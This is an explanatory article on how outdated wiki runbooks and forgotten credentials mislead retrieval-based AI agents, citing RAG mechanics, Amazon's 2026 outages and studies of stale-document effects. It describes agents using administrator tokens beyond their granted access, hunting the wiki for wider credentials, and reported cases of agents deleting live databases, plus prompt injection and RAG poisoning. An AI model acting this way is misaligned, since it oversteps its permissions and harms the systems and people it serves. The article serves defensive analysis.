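# Outdated instructions and forgotten credentials in company wikis as a risk for AI agents

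## What does an AI agent do with a company's internal wiki?

An internal wiki is a company's shared, editable documentation, where employees write down how things work and how to do them. It usually runs on a product such as Atlassian's Confluence or Microsoft's SharePoint. *Data from Information Repositories* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques, lists what an intruder can expect to find in Confluence, including policies and procedures, network diagrams, system documentation, project schedules, snippets of source code, and passwords for testing and development.

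Companies now connect AI agents to these wikis. An agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as run a search, edit a page or issue a command on a server. Atlassian, which launched custom agents in Confluence in May 2024, reports more than 5 million agent invocations a month. Some agents answer employees' questions about expenses or leave. Others draft pages, match invoices or help engineers repair systems.

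Many wiki pages are out of date, though, and some contain passwords that still work. An agent that reads such a page may pass on wrong advice, carry out an outdated instruction, or log in with a password that nobody meant it to have. All of this can happen without an attacker, on pages that were once correct and with passwords that someone had a reason to paste there.

### An old runbook

A runbook is a page of step-by-step instructions for operating or repairing a system. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes the runbooks that one software team relied on when it was given an agent. The collection started at 57 files and about 61,000 words. It had a page for every automatic alarm, explaining how to verify the alarm and what to do about it. Some pages were much longer than others, depending on who wrote them and how busy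 that person was.

Runbooks often involve credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity to a system and carry that identity's permissions. *Credential*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives formal definitions that likewise center on binding an identity to something its holder possesses. In practice, a system that receives a plain password or token checks the string but does not verify who entered it.

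In an invented example, an engineer at a retailer wrote a runbook three years ago called "Recovering the orders database". Near the end is a command that restores last night's backup onto a server named orders-db-1. The engineer pasted an administrator token beneath the command because the restore tool didn't accept ordinary accounts and colleagues kept getting stuck at that step at night. A year later the company moved the database to a cloud service, shut down orders-db-1 and wrote a new recovery page, but nobody updated or deleted the old one.

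The old runbook is now a stale page, meaning that it was correct when the engineer wrote it and no longer is, but still looks current to anyone who opens it. The new page has superseded it and now applies instead. The old page's validity period, the time during which its guidance applied, ended on the day of the migration. A runbook stays valid until the system it describes changes, whether that takes a month or three years. The token is a forgotten credential, one that stays in a readable place after its purpose has ended, and it may or may not still work.

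### How the page reaches the model

The language model was not trained on the retailer's wiki, so its information about the orders database comes from retrieval, which means searching a document store and adding the passages found to the model's input before it answers or acts. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. None of its steps filters out the old runbook.

First, software copies the wiki's pages into an index, often without anyone choosing which ones. Microsoft, for example, automatically indexes a customer's text-based SharePoint files for its Copilot assistant. Administrators can exclude particular sites but cannot turn the indexing off.

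Next, the software splits each page into passages. *Retrieval*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage with an overlap of 400 between neighbours, or roughly 600 words with an overlap of 300. (Tokens here are the word fragments in which models count text, not access tokens like the one in the runbook.) Splitting can separate a warning from the instructions it applies to. Suppose a colleague had typed "We have moved, see the new page" at the top of the old runbook, and the restore command came 1,100 words further down. Only the first passage, which covers words 1 to 600, would contain the warning. The command would be in two later passages, most likely together with the administrator token, which is right beneath it.

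An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. D'Antonio and Xie's system used 1,536 numbers per passage. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, even when they share no words. In OpenAI's example, the sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 65% for similarity of meaning to the question "When did we go to the moon?", while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%. Keyword matching scores them 0% and 40%, so it ranks the moon cake sentence first.

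When a question or an alarm comes in, the same embedding model turns it into an embedding, and the search returns the passages nearest to it. D'Antonio and Xie passed the top five to their agent, while OpenAI's service returns up to ten by default. The software pastes these passages into the language model's input alongside the question. The model therefore receives the text of an old runbook, but it receives the page's metadata, such as its owner, last review, expiry date and replacement, only if someone recorded it and the system is built to include it.

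Agents can also search the wiki themselves, repeatedly, in the middle of a task. *DevOps Agent Runbooks*, documentation from Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, includes a sample instruction for customers that sends an incident-handling agent to Confluence. According to the sample, the search tool returns only a fragment of a page, and the agent needs a second tool to read the rest. An agent that takes this extra step can find the warning at the top of the old runbook. The sample also describes the Confluence pages as containing "very helpful information", which recommends the whole wiki to the agent before it has opened any page. D'Antonio and Xie's instructions likewise had the agent consult the runbooks before using any other tool.

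An agent that reads the live wiki instead of a copy avoids the delay before the copy reflects changes. OpenAI notes, for example, that passages from a deleted file may keep appearing in results for a short period. But a live connection gives the agent only the current text of a page, which for the old runbook is three years old. Atlassian's claim that an agent using its live connection "reads what is true right now" is therefore accurate only if the page is up to date.

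### Why an old page can rank above its replacement

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a query with embedding $q$ and a passage with embedding $p$ it is

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

which is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Nothing else goes into the formula. It has no term for the date of the passage, and none for its authority, the standing of a source to settle a question inside the organisation. A date can influence the score only if somebody typed it into the passage, and then only as a few more words among hundreds.

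Suppose the alarm reads "orders database down, restore from backup". The old runbook uses those same words, while the new page uses terms from the cloud provider's manuals, such as "clusters" and "point-in-time recovery". A search that is working as designed may well score the old passage higher.

Similar wording on both pages doesn't help search find the new one either. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions. The best measured evidence comes from software manuals. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, asked a standard retrieval system about a setting called "bias" in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The setting was only added in version 2.1. Although the question named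 version 2.0, the search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, behind later pages that document the setting. Similarity therefore barely accounts for version, whether the right page is the older or the newer one, and an engineer in the middle of an outage is unlikely to name a version at all.

Many commercial products add re-ranking, a second ordering of the results by criteria beyond similarity, such as date or source. Atlassian says that its Rovo search combines embeddings with recency, project and signs of what people clicked on. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes date filters and a ranking by recency and quality. The plain formula therefore overstates the problem for a company that uses such a product, but describes it fairly for one that built its own search from standard parts. Even so, recency is only a rough guide to whether a page is still valid.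 If it means the date of the last edit, an employee who corrects a typo in the old runbook makes it the newest page on the subject. Ranking by clicks can also favor the old page, which has had a year longer to collect them. Atlassian advises customers that its AI answers work best when their site is full of "detailed, up-to-date content".

### Three hazards in one page

The most obvious hazard is that the agent retrieves an instruction that no longer applies. If orders-db-1 is gone, the restore command fails and the company loses a few minutes during an outage. But engineers sometimes keep an old server name and point it at the new machine so that older programs keep working. In that case the command runs and may overwrite live orders with a backup. Similar problems can occur outside engineering. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer et al., 2026) discusses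 agents that handle purchasing, where a written procedure might allow price deviations below EUR 250 for preferred suppliers. If the company lowers that limit but leaves the old procedure on the wiki, an agent could keep approving invoices that a person should have reviewed.

A forgotten credential that still works is a different problem from an outdated instruction, because the page is accurate. Such credentials can last for years. GitGuardian (2026), a company that detects exposed credentials, reports that 64% of valid secrets from 2022 remained unrevoked in 2026, though that figure isn't specific to wikis. Products such as Copilot and Rovo show an agent only the pages that the person using it could already open. This usefully limits what the agent can read, but not what access a credential on those pages grants. The retailer may have given its agent read-only access to the database, but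 with the token in its input, the agent could use an administrator's permissions. Even if the agent never uses the token, it can do harm by quoting the passage in a support ticket, where more people will see it.

The token may also fail because somebody revoked it but forgot to remove it from the page. This is often safe, but the agent still has a database to restore, and it now has an error message showing that it lacks access. It may stop and report the problem, or it may search the wiki for another administrator token. Semantic search handles that query very well, and MITRE's catalogue gives reason to expect credentials in a wiki. The failed token can therefore lead the agent to find a working one, possibly with wider permissions and for a system unrelated to orders.

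### When the reader is an agent

People have always followed bad runbooks, but the retailer's main protection until now was knowledge that nobody had written down. An on-call engineer who sees "orders-db-1" remembers the migration, or at least the complaints about it, and stops. D'Antonio and Xie expect human operators to fall back on intuition where a runbook is incomplete, and point out that their own operators came from the team that had developed the service. A newcomer without that background can ask someone.

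The agent has no memory of the migration unless a record of it appears in its input. Some systems do store records of earlier work, and D'Antonio and Xie's agent could look up its previous responses to tickets, but such records go out of date like any other page. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on an agent that diagnoses faults in large-scale infrastructure, rightly concludes that past incidents supply hypotheses and tests but do not establish the current state of the system. The agent has to verify each hypothesis against current evidence. For the old runbook, this would mean checking that orders-db-1 exists, and what it now is, before restoring anything to it. The agent also can't ask a colleague unless developers have built in a step for that.

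The agent in D'Antonio and Xie's study also worked quickly, posting its first comment a median of 36 seconds after a ticket arrived, across 232 incidents over 17 weeks. It only commented, so a stale page would have produced bad advice quickly, but engineers would still have decided whether to follow it. That human decision is becoming optional. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) describes a product that draws on runbooks, among other sources, and triages incidents autonomously. AWS now says its Ops Agent checks whether each action is safe before running it and confirms afterwards that the problem is gone. How much the safety check helps with a stale command depends on what it examines, because a restore command can be well formed and permitted but still target the wrong machine.

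Agents also read wiki pages more often than people do. An outdated runbook might once have misled one engineer a year, but an agent can read the same page 200 times in a week, which a company can see in Atlassian's usage statistics.

### Stale pages and planted text

Security researchers have studied harmful text in an agent's input extensively, but mostly text that an attacker put there. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In document poisoning, the attacker plants false material where the agent's search will find it. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* defines this technique as an adversary injecting malicious content into the indexed data, perhaps worded so that it always comes up for a particular question.

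No adversary planted the old runbook. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) explicitly makes this distinction for its own documents, which were genuine and once correct but became harmful because the conditions they depended on had changed. In the experiments, such documents still led models to give wrong answers to many questions they had answered correctly unaided.

A company can guard against planted text by restricting who may write to the wiki, or by scanning for passages that try to command the model. Neither measure works against an outdated runbook. The engineer who wrote it was authorised to edit the wiki, and a scanner that flagged pages for telling the reader to run a command would flag every runbook the company has.

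MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* describes an intruder who uses a company's own language model to collect passwords from internal documents that were inadvertently indexed for search. The intruder doesn't need to plant anything, because the credentials are already in the documents. The same search that brings the company's agent the administrator token beneath the restore command would also bring it to the intruder.

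## How common is outdated wiki content, and what harm has it done?

Several outages hit Amazon's shopping website within one week in March 2026. Amazon said in a published statement that one of them was partly caused by an engineer following "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal ...".

According to Amazon's statement, the outage happened after an engineer acted on wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from outdated material in an internal wiki. Amazon's systems then allowed the mistake to have "broader impact than it should have", so some safeguard was missing or too weak. Amazon did not name the tool or publish the wiki page, the advice or the engineer's change. It said that it had updated its internal guidance, which could mean that it corrected the wiki or that it told engineers to be more careful with AI advice.

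The word "inferred" suggests that the bad advice may not have been written on the page. Suppose a wiki page lists two servers as spares, but both have since gone into service. An engineer asks an AI tool where to try out a risky change, and the tool recommends one of the two because of the outdated description, even though the page contains no instructions. If something like this happened at Amazon, the risk extends beyond runbooks to any page that describes how systems are set up.

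A person made the change at Amazon. Retellings that have an AI agent taking the website down on its own are wrong, and they confuse the case with others in which an agent gave the command itself, such as the deletion of a database at the software company PocketOS. Loose wording may have contributed to the confusion. The Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Amazon as blaming advice from "an agent", but the statement on Amazon's website reads "an AI tool".

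Human approval, which D'Antonio and Xie's team relied on, can fail to stop bad advice. At Amazon, an engineer decided whether to act and followed the bad advice anyway. Amazon has not explained why the engineer trusted it. One plausible reason is that a freshly written answer lacks the signs of age a reader might notice on the wiki page itself, such as a three-year-old date or the name of a team that no longer exists.

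### Which outage involved the wiki?

During the March 2 outage, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On March 5, the website failed for about six hours, leaving shoppers unable to check out or see prices, and another 6.3 million orders were reportedly lost. Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

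Amazon has not said which incident involved the wiki. Nothing public connects the old page to the six-hour outage, although the headline of Roytburg's article could suggest a connection. There is some evidence that the wiki was involved in the March 2 incident. Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders* cites an internal review that named Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as one of the primary contributors to that incident. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. If both accounts are correct and cover the same set of incidents, the advice came from Q, and an outdated wiki played a part in the loss of 120,000 orders. This is an inference, though, because Amazon's statement doesn't mention Q or give a date.

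### What is in dispute

Amazon wrote its statement to rebut a Financial Times report. According to Rogelberg, the newspaper had seen internal papers for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The papers described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault causes widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that the trend went back to the third quarter.

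Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw both versions of the document, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, and Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) credit CNBC with reporting the deletion. Amazon did not address the deletion in its statement. Whoever made the edit may have wanted to hide a real cause, or may have removed a claim that the evidence didn't support. Which of these happened is not clear from the reporting.

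Amazon and the newspaper contradict each other less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Amazon's count of one incident covers a single week's outages, whereas the deleted line described a trend over months. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, but the phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes" is broader. It arguably includes changes that an engineer types by hand on the advice of an AI tool. The wiki incident would fit the deleted description.

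Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, since the same statement describes an AI tool giving the bad advice. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant who writes about AWS, dates the statement to March 11 and counts it as Amazon's second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks. Quinn writes that the tool "read stale docs and gave an engineer bad advice", and thinks this is a poor defense.

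Amazon's position makes some sense if "cause" means the weakness that most needs fixing. An engineer who had read the old page directly might have made the same mistake, and a better safeguard would have kept the damage small either way. But without the tool, the engineer might have found a newer page or asked a colleague. Judging the tool's role would require knowing what the page contained and how the engineer would otherwise have looked for an answer. Based on what Amazon has published, the page, the tool and the weak safeguard all seem to have contributed.

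Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to Rogelberg, the Financial Times had reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety instead reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 critical retail systems, with extra approvals and documentation, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that engineers must get two reviews before a change goes live. As described, these rules cover changes to critical systems whether or not AI was used, so Amazon could have introduced them and still truthfully deny a rule aimed at AI.

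Articles about the outages often mention other AI mishaps that had nothing to do with old pages. In December 2025, Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted and replaced part of a live AWS system, which Amazon blamed on misconfigured access controls. Nolan reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's website and database while updating the site. Grigorev later recovered the data. The agent had treated the live system as safe to delete, as an agent following the old runbook might, but the error came from the setup of a new laptop, not from documentation.

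### How many credentials are outside code?

One incident can't show how often wikis contain dangerous pages. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives some figures for credentials, which it calls secrets. GitGuardian sells software that detects them, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

GitGuardian found that 28% of leaked-credential incidents in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, while 68% were only in code and 4% were in both. On these numbers, a company that scans only its code would miss seven out of every eight incidents in its other tools. According to GitGuardian, leaks happen outside code because people paste keys into chats and pages to speed up troubleshooting, and because these tools lack the reviews and automatic checks that code usually goes through.

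The 28% is a share of incidents, not of wiki pages, and GitGuardian gives no separate figure for Confluence. GitGuardian also doesn't describe its sample. The data presumably come from customers who connected these tools to its scanner, since outsiders can't read a company's Slack messages. A customer who connected only code would contribute no incidents from these tools, so the true share could be higher. Companies that pay for a scanner may also differ from companies that don't.

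GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, against 43.7% of those only in code. The gap is 13 percentage points, which makes an incident outside code about 30% more likely to be critical, not "13% more likely" as GitGuardian's summary states. GitGuardian's software scores each secret from 0 to 100 on contextual signals, including where it found the secret, and counts 85 or more as critical. Part of the gap may therefore come from the scoring method.

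People seem to be less careful with secrets when they store them privately. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It explains that teams assume a secret does less harm where the public can't see it. The same assumption would apply to an internal wiki, although GitGuardian did not measure that.

In 2022, GitGuardian collected credentials from public code on GitHub and confirmed that they worked. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and 64% a year later. These figures don't cover wikis, where credentials might last longer because nobody sends warnings like the emails GitGuardian sends to people who publish a secret on GitHub. Credentials in wikis might also stop working sooner, if companies replace their passwords more diligently than the hobbyists who also publish code on GitHub.

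The 64% also leaves out every credential that was already dead in 2022, so it doesn't measure the chance that a token in an old runbook works. A better guide is GitGuardian's scan of private code servers and software registries that organisations had accidentally left open to the internet. GitGuardian found that 12% of the 57,000 secrets on the code servers worked, as did 15% of the 23,000 in the registries. These are minimums, because GitGuardian can't test every kind of credential automatically. If old credentials in a wiki were similar, most would fail, but an agent that found twenty would still have two or three that worked.

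### How much documentation is out of date?

Outdated instructions are harder to count than forgotten credentials, because a scanner can often recognise a token by its format but can recognise an outdated instruction only by comparing it with the current facts. Researchers can automate that comparison for software documentation, because the facts are in the code.

*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) did this for README files, which introduce a project to its users, and for the public wikis that projects can keep on GitHub. A program extracted the names of functions, files and similar items from the documentation. If a name was still there after developers had deleted every instance of it from the code, the program counted the reference as outdated. More than a quarter of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects had at least one, as Tan, Wagner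 and Treude (2023) report in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) applied the same method to instructions for agents. Developers often keep a file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md with their code, and a coding agent reads it at the start of every session to learn how the project works. Treude and Baltes searched these files in a random sample of 356 public repositories for names that were in the code when developers first saved the file but have since disappeared. They flagged at least one such reference in 82 repositories, or 23.0%. One file directed agents to a script that no longer exists, and another named a function that developers had apparently renamed.

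Most individual references were fine. Of the 18,048 that the program could verify, it flagged 230, or 1.27%, and the median affected repository had just one. The two percentages are compatible because each repository had about 51 references on average. If every reference had the same independent probability $r$ of being stale, the chance that a collection of $n$ references contained at least one stale one would be

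$$P = 1-(1-r)^n$$

For $r = 0.0127$ and $n = 51$, this gives about 48%. The measured 23.0% is lower because the references, including the stale ones, are unevenly spread across repositories. Similarly, a large wiki can be likely to contain a wrong sentence even when nearly all its sentences are right. How often an agent would read the wrong sentence depends on which pages it retrieves.

One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references by hand and judged 32 to be real errors, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. Many of the false alarms were ordinary English words that the program had mistaken for code. The program also missed any reference that developers added after the first version of the file. False alarms raise the 23.0% figure and missed references lower it, and Treude and Baltes treat it as evidence that the method works rather than as a precise rate. They did not test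 how agents respond to stale references. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) study that question in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*.

A cruder sign of neglect is a file that nobody has edited since it was created. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found 24 of these among about 100 AGENTS.md files, all in projects that developers had kept working on after creating the file. An unedited file may still be correct, so this measures attention more than accuracy. Developers updated many of the other files regularly, and 17 had between 16 and 20 saved versions.

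All of these studies used public software projects, and none measured a company's private wiki or runbooks. There are reasons to expect those to be more outdated. Agent instruction files have had less time to go out of date. A CLAUDE.md file written for Claude Code can't be older than that product, which Anthropic introduced in early 2025, while the retailer's runbook is three years old. Instruction files also sit beside the code, where a developer who renames something may notice them, whereas a wiki is usually a separate product. But a company may maintain its most important runbooks better than volunteers maintain a README, so the public figures may not apply to companies.

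The method would catch only some of the outdated content in a wiki. A program could compare the server names in a runbook with a list of running servers, and would flag orders-db-1 unless somebody had pointed the old name at the new machine. An outdated approval limit on a purchasing page would be much harder to detect, because the current limit may exist only in another document or in an email from the finance department.

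## Why do language models believe an outdated document?

Companies connect language models to their documents because a model's training leaves gaps and goes out of date. This only works if the model gives a document priority over what it learned in training. The model then gives an outdated document the same priority, unless something in its input shows that the document no longer applies.

In their September 2026 study, Ahmed and colleagues tested this with guidance that had once been correct. They collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official guidance changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, until new guidance withdrew or narrowed the advice. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under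 which courts deferred to federal agencies. Each reversal comes with a question, the current and superseded answers, and two short documents in the same format, one supporting each answer.

### Overturning a correct answer

If a model answers wrongly after reading an outdated document, the document may not be to blame, because the model might have been wrong anyway. Ahmed and colleagues therefore asked every question without a document first, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then asked these again with the outdated document in the input. Their measure P is the share of correct answers that the document overturned:

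$$P=\frac{\text{questions answered correctly alone but not with the outdated document}}{\text{questions answered correctly alone}}$$

Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly on its own, but gets three of those eight wrong once it has the outdated documents. P is then 3/8, or 37.5%. The two questions it got wrong at the start don't count. An answer too vague to grade counts as overturned, but most of the overturned answers that Ahmed and colleagues examined closely plainly repeated the old advice. They graded the answers with another language model, whose grades matched those of human graders on 185 of 200 answers.

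The first test used the medical questions and two small open models, which anyone can download. The document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation, and the prompt gave no instructions for using it. This line overturned 30% of correct answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. (The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.) Ahmed and colleagues then added an instruction to follow the documentation wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. The share of correct answers overturned rose to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. In each model, the instruction turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected none.

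The higher figures partly measure how well models follow instructions, because a model that gave the current answer would have been ignoring its instructions. The lower figures are therefore better evidence of how models treat documents by default. But the higher figures may better predict how a company's agent will behave, because developers often encourage agents to rely on the documents, as in D'Antonio and Xie's instructions and the AWS sample.

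Labels can have a similar effect. When Ahmed and colleagues introduced the outdated line as the "most current" documentation but left out the instruction to follow it, P rose from 37% to 61% for Qwen. For Llama it rose from 30% to 34%, which could be chance. A system that presents every page it finds as current company guidance may unintentionally have the same effect.

With both the label and the instruction in place, the results varied widely by subject:

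| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

P was lowest in software for three of the four models. Larger models were not consistently better protected, and in medicine they did worse than the smaller ones. High accuracy in a subject did not give consistent protection either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly on its own, yet outdated documents overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Its P was much lower in the other subjects, at 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though those samples were small.

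When six open models were instructed to follow the document, current medical guidance corrected between 97% and 100% of the answers they had got wrong on their own. This makes the problem hard to fix by teaching models to distrust documents in general, because they would also become less likely to accept correct updates.

### Knowing the date is not enough

A good reader would follow a document while it applies and stop when it no longer does. The second measure, G, captures this. It is the share of questions on which the model gives the document's answer while the document is valid, minus the same share after something has superseded it:

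$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{superseded}}$$

If a model follows nine of ten documents while they are valid and eight after they have lapsed, G is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A perfect model would follow all ten while they are valid and none afterwards, for a G of 1. G is 0 both for a model that always follows documents and for one that always ignores them, so it has to be read together with how often the model follows valid documents.

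To measure G, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old guidance stopped applying. They asked each question twice with the same document and the same two possible answers, and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The document was still valid on the first date but not on the second. In one version of the test, the model saw only the document's date and the date of the question. In the other two, it also saw when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

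| Model | G with dates only | G with end date in a sentence | G with end date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases. With the end date, it switched in all 50, whether the end date was given in a sentence or a table. Llama-70B switched in 7 cases with dates alone, 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

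The low scores with dates alone are not entirely the models' fault, because a document's age doesn't show whether it is still correct. For example, a purchasing page from March 2023 might let an agent approve price deviations below EUR 250. Someone who reads it in December 2026 can tell that it is more than three years old, but not whether the limit has changed, unless they have heard about the change elsewhere. A page on fire exits may be just as old and still correct.

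A line such as "this limit applied until 30 June 2025" gives the end date, so the model only has to compare two dates. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a page needs to include than of whether models can spot outdated pages. Large models can apply a written validity period. The researchers found the end dates themselves for the experiment, and in a company an employee would have to do that.

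Ahmed and colleagues also examined the internal workings of the two large models. A model represents each piece of its input as lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question, and copied the numbers for that date from the "still valid" prompt into the "lapsed" one. Both models shifted back towards the old answer. Copying the numbers for the document's own date had almost no effect. The shift is to be expected, because copying the question date's numbers at the first layer is little more than changing the date. It is more informative that the parts of the network that carried the effect to the answer also handled ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. This suggests that the models have no special mechanism for judging whether guidance still applies. The evidence comes from at most 20 cases per model,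 all chosen because the model already switched correctly.

Recognising a document as outdated may not be enough either. In a separate test, Llama-8B had to label medical recommendations as current, superseded or uncertain, and it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. It then had to answer questions with the same recommendations in its input and an instruction to follow them. It failed on 35 of the 53 questions that it could answer without them. However, it had also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so its labels were not very reliable. When a model labels so many recommendations as superseded, the label may give it little reason to disregard one.

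Some dates can make this problem worse. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. Each version had the date of its last edit and a collection date, the day the copy was supposedly made. The collection date has no bearing on which text is newer. The researchers asked what was true on a particular day. They gave one version that day as its collection date and the other version the following day, then swapped the two dates.

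Qwen2.5-72B gave the newer answer 77.1% of the time when the newer version had the matching date, but 28.3% of the time when the older version had it. This rate dropped by between 38 and 51 percentage points for all five open models in the main test, and telling models to ignore collection dates did not solve the problem.

Ahmed and colleagues found that dates do little, but they gave the model one document to follow or reject. Here the model had two versions to choose between, and a matching date apparently served as a label for the right one. The effect nearly disappeared when the collection dates were months after the day the question was about. For a wiki, the risk is that indexing software copies the old runbook this morning and stamps it with today's date, which then matches the engineer's question about today.

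### When the model has no answer of its own

P only covers questions that a model can answer without help, and very few questions about the contents of a company's wiki fit that description. No public model learned in training that the retailer moved its orders database. The model therefore has no correct answer for the old runbook to replace, and the relevant comparison is between a model with an outdated page and a model with no page.

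*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan et al., 2025), short for "How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation", made this comparison on a large scale. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, using software to find sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with both the current and the outdated answer. One question is about who holds the British royal office of Master of the Horse, which had passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. The collection has 96,124 questions, and the main tests used 10,000 of them.

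The models could reply "Unsure", so the graders sorted replies into correct answers, admissions of uncertainty and wrong answers, which Ouyang and colleagues call harmful. Without any passages, the models mostly declined to answer. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was unsure 97% of the time. The researchers then supplied an outdated passage and an irrelevant one. The share of wrong answers rose from 2% to 71% for Qwen, from 15% to 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29% to 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

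The outdated passages also produced a few more correct answers, but many more wrong ones. Llama-70B's correct answers rose by 2.5 percentage points and its wrong answers by 54, or more than 20 extra errors for each extra correct answer. On this measure, an outdated passage was clearly worse than no passage. A company that prefers an occasional wrong answer to constant refusals might tolerate some extra errors, but it would be unlikely to accept that ratio.

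The prompt gave the models some warning by stating today's date and when each passage was last modified, and by asking for an up-to-date answer. But the passages were only months old, and nothing in them indicated that the fact had since changed. A person with the same passage would probably have answered "Lord de Mauley" too, so the models didn't necessarily reason badly about the evidence they had. But HoH does show how completely one plausible passage can override a model's caution. The retailer is in the same situation whenever search returns the old runbook and misses the new page.

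Models are much less likely to give an outdated value when they can say they are unsure, but agents often lack that option. An agent that calls a tool may have to fill in a required field, such as a server name or an amount. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models whose incomplete memory of earlier work had left them with a stale, wrong number. The most capable models always declined to commit to a wrong value in free text, but they entered the stale number 72% to 100% of the time when they had to give a number and could not decline. Tests that allow free-text answers may therefore make an agent look safer than it is when it has to fill in required fields.

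### When the current page is there too

Retrieving the new page along with the old one reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. Ouyang and colleagues gave models one current passage and two irrelevant ones, and in another test replaced one of the irrelevant passages with an outdated one. Llama-70B's correct answers fell from 93% to 81%, and its wrong answers rose from 4% to 14%. Correct answers also fell from 93% to 78% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 54% for Qwen-7B.

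The order of the passages also affected accuracy. When the input contained only a current and an outdated passage, Llama-70B was right 90% of the time with the newer one first and 75% with it last. Qwen-7B was right 42% of the time with the newer one first and 70% with it last, so no single order would suit both models.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found a similar effect in a more controlled experiment. They gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced any older one it contradicted. With one current and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the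 models gave the obsolete answer.

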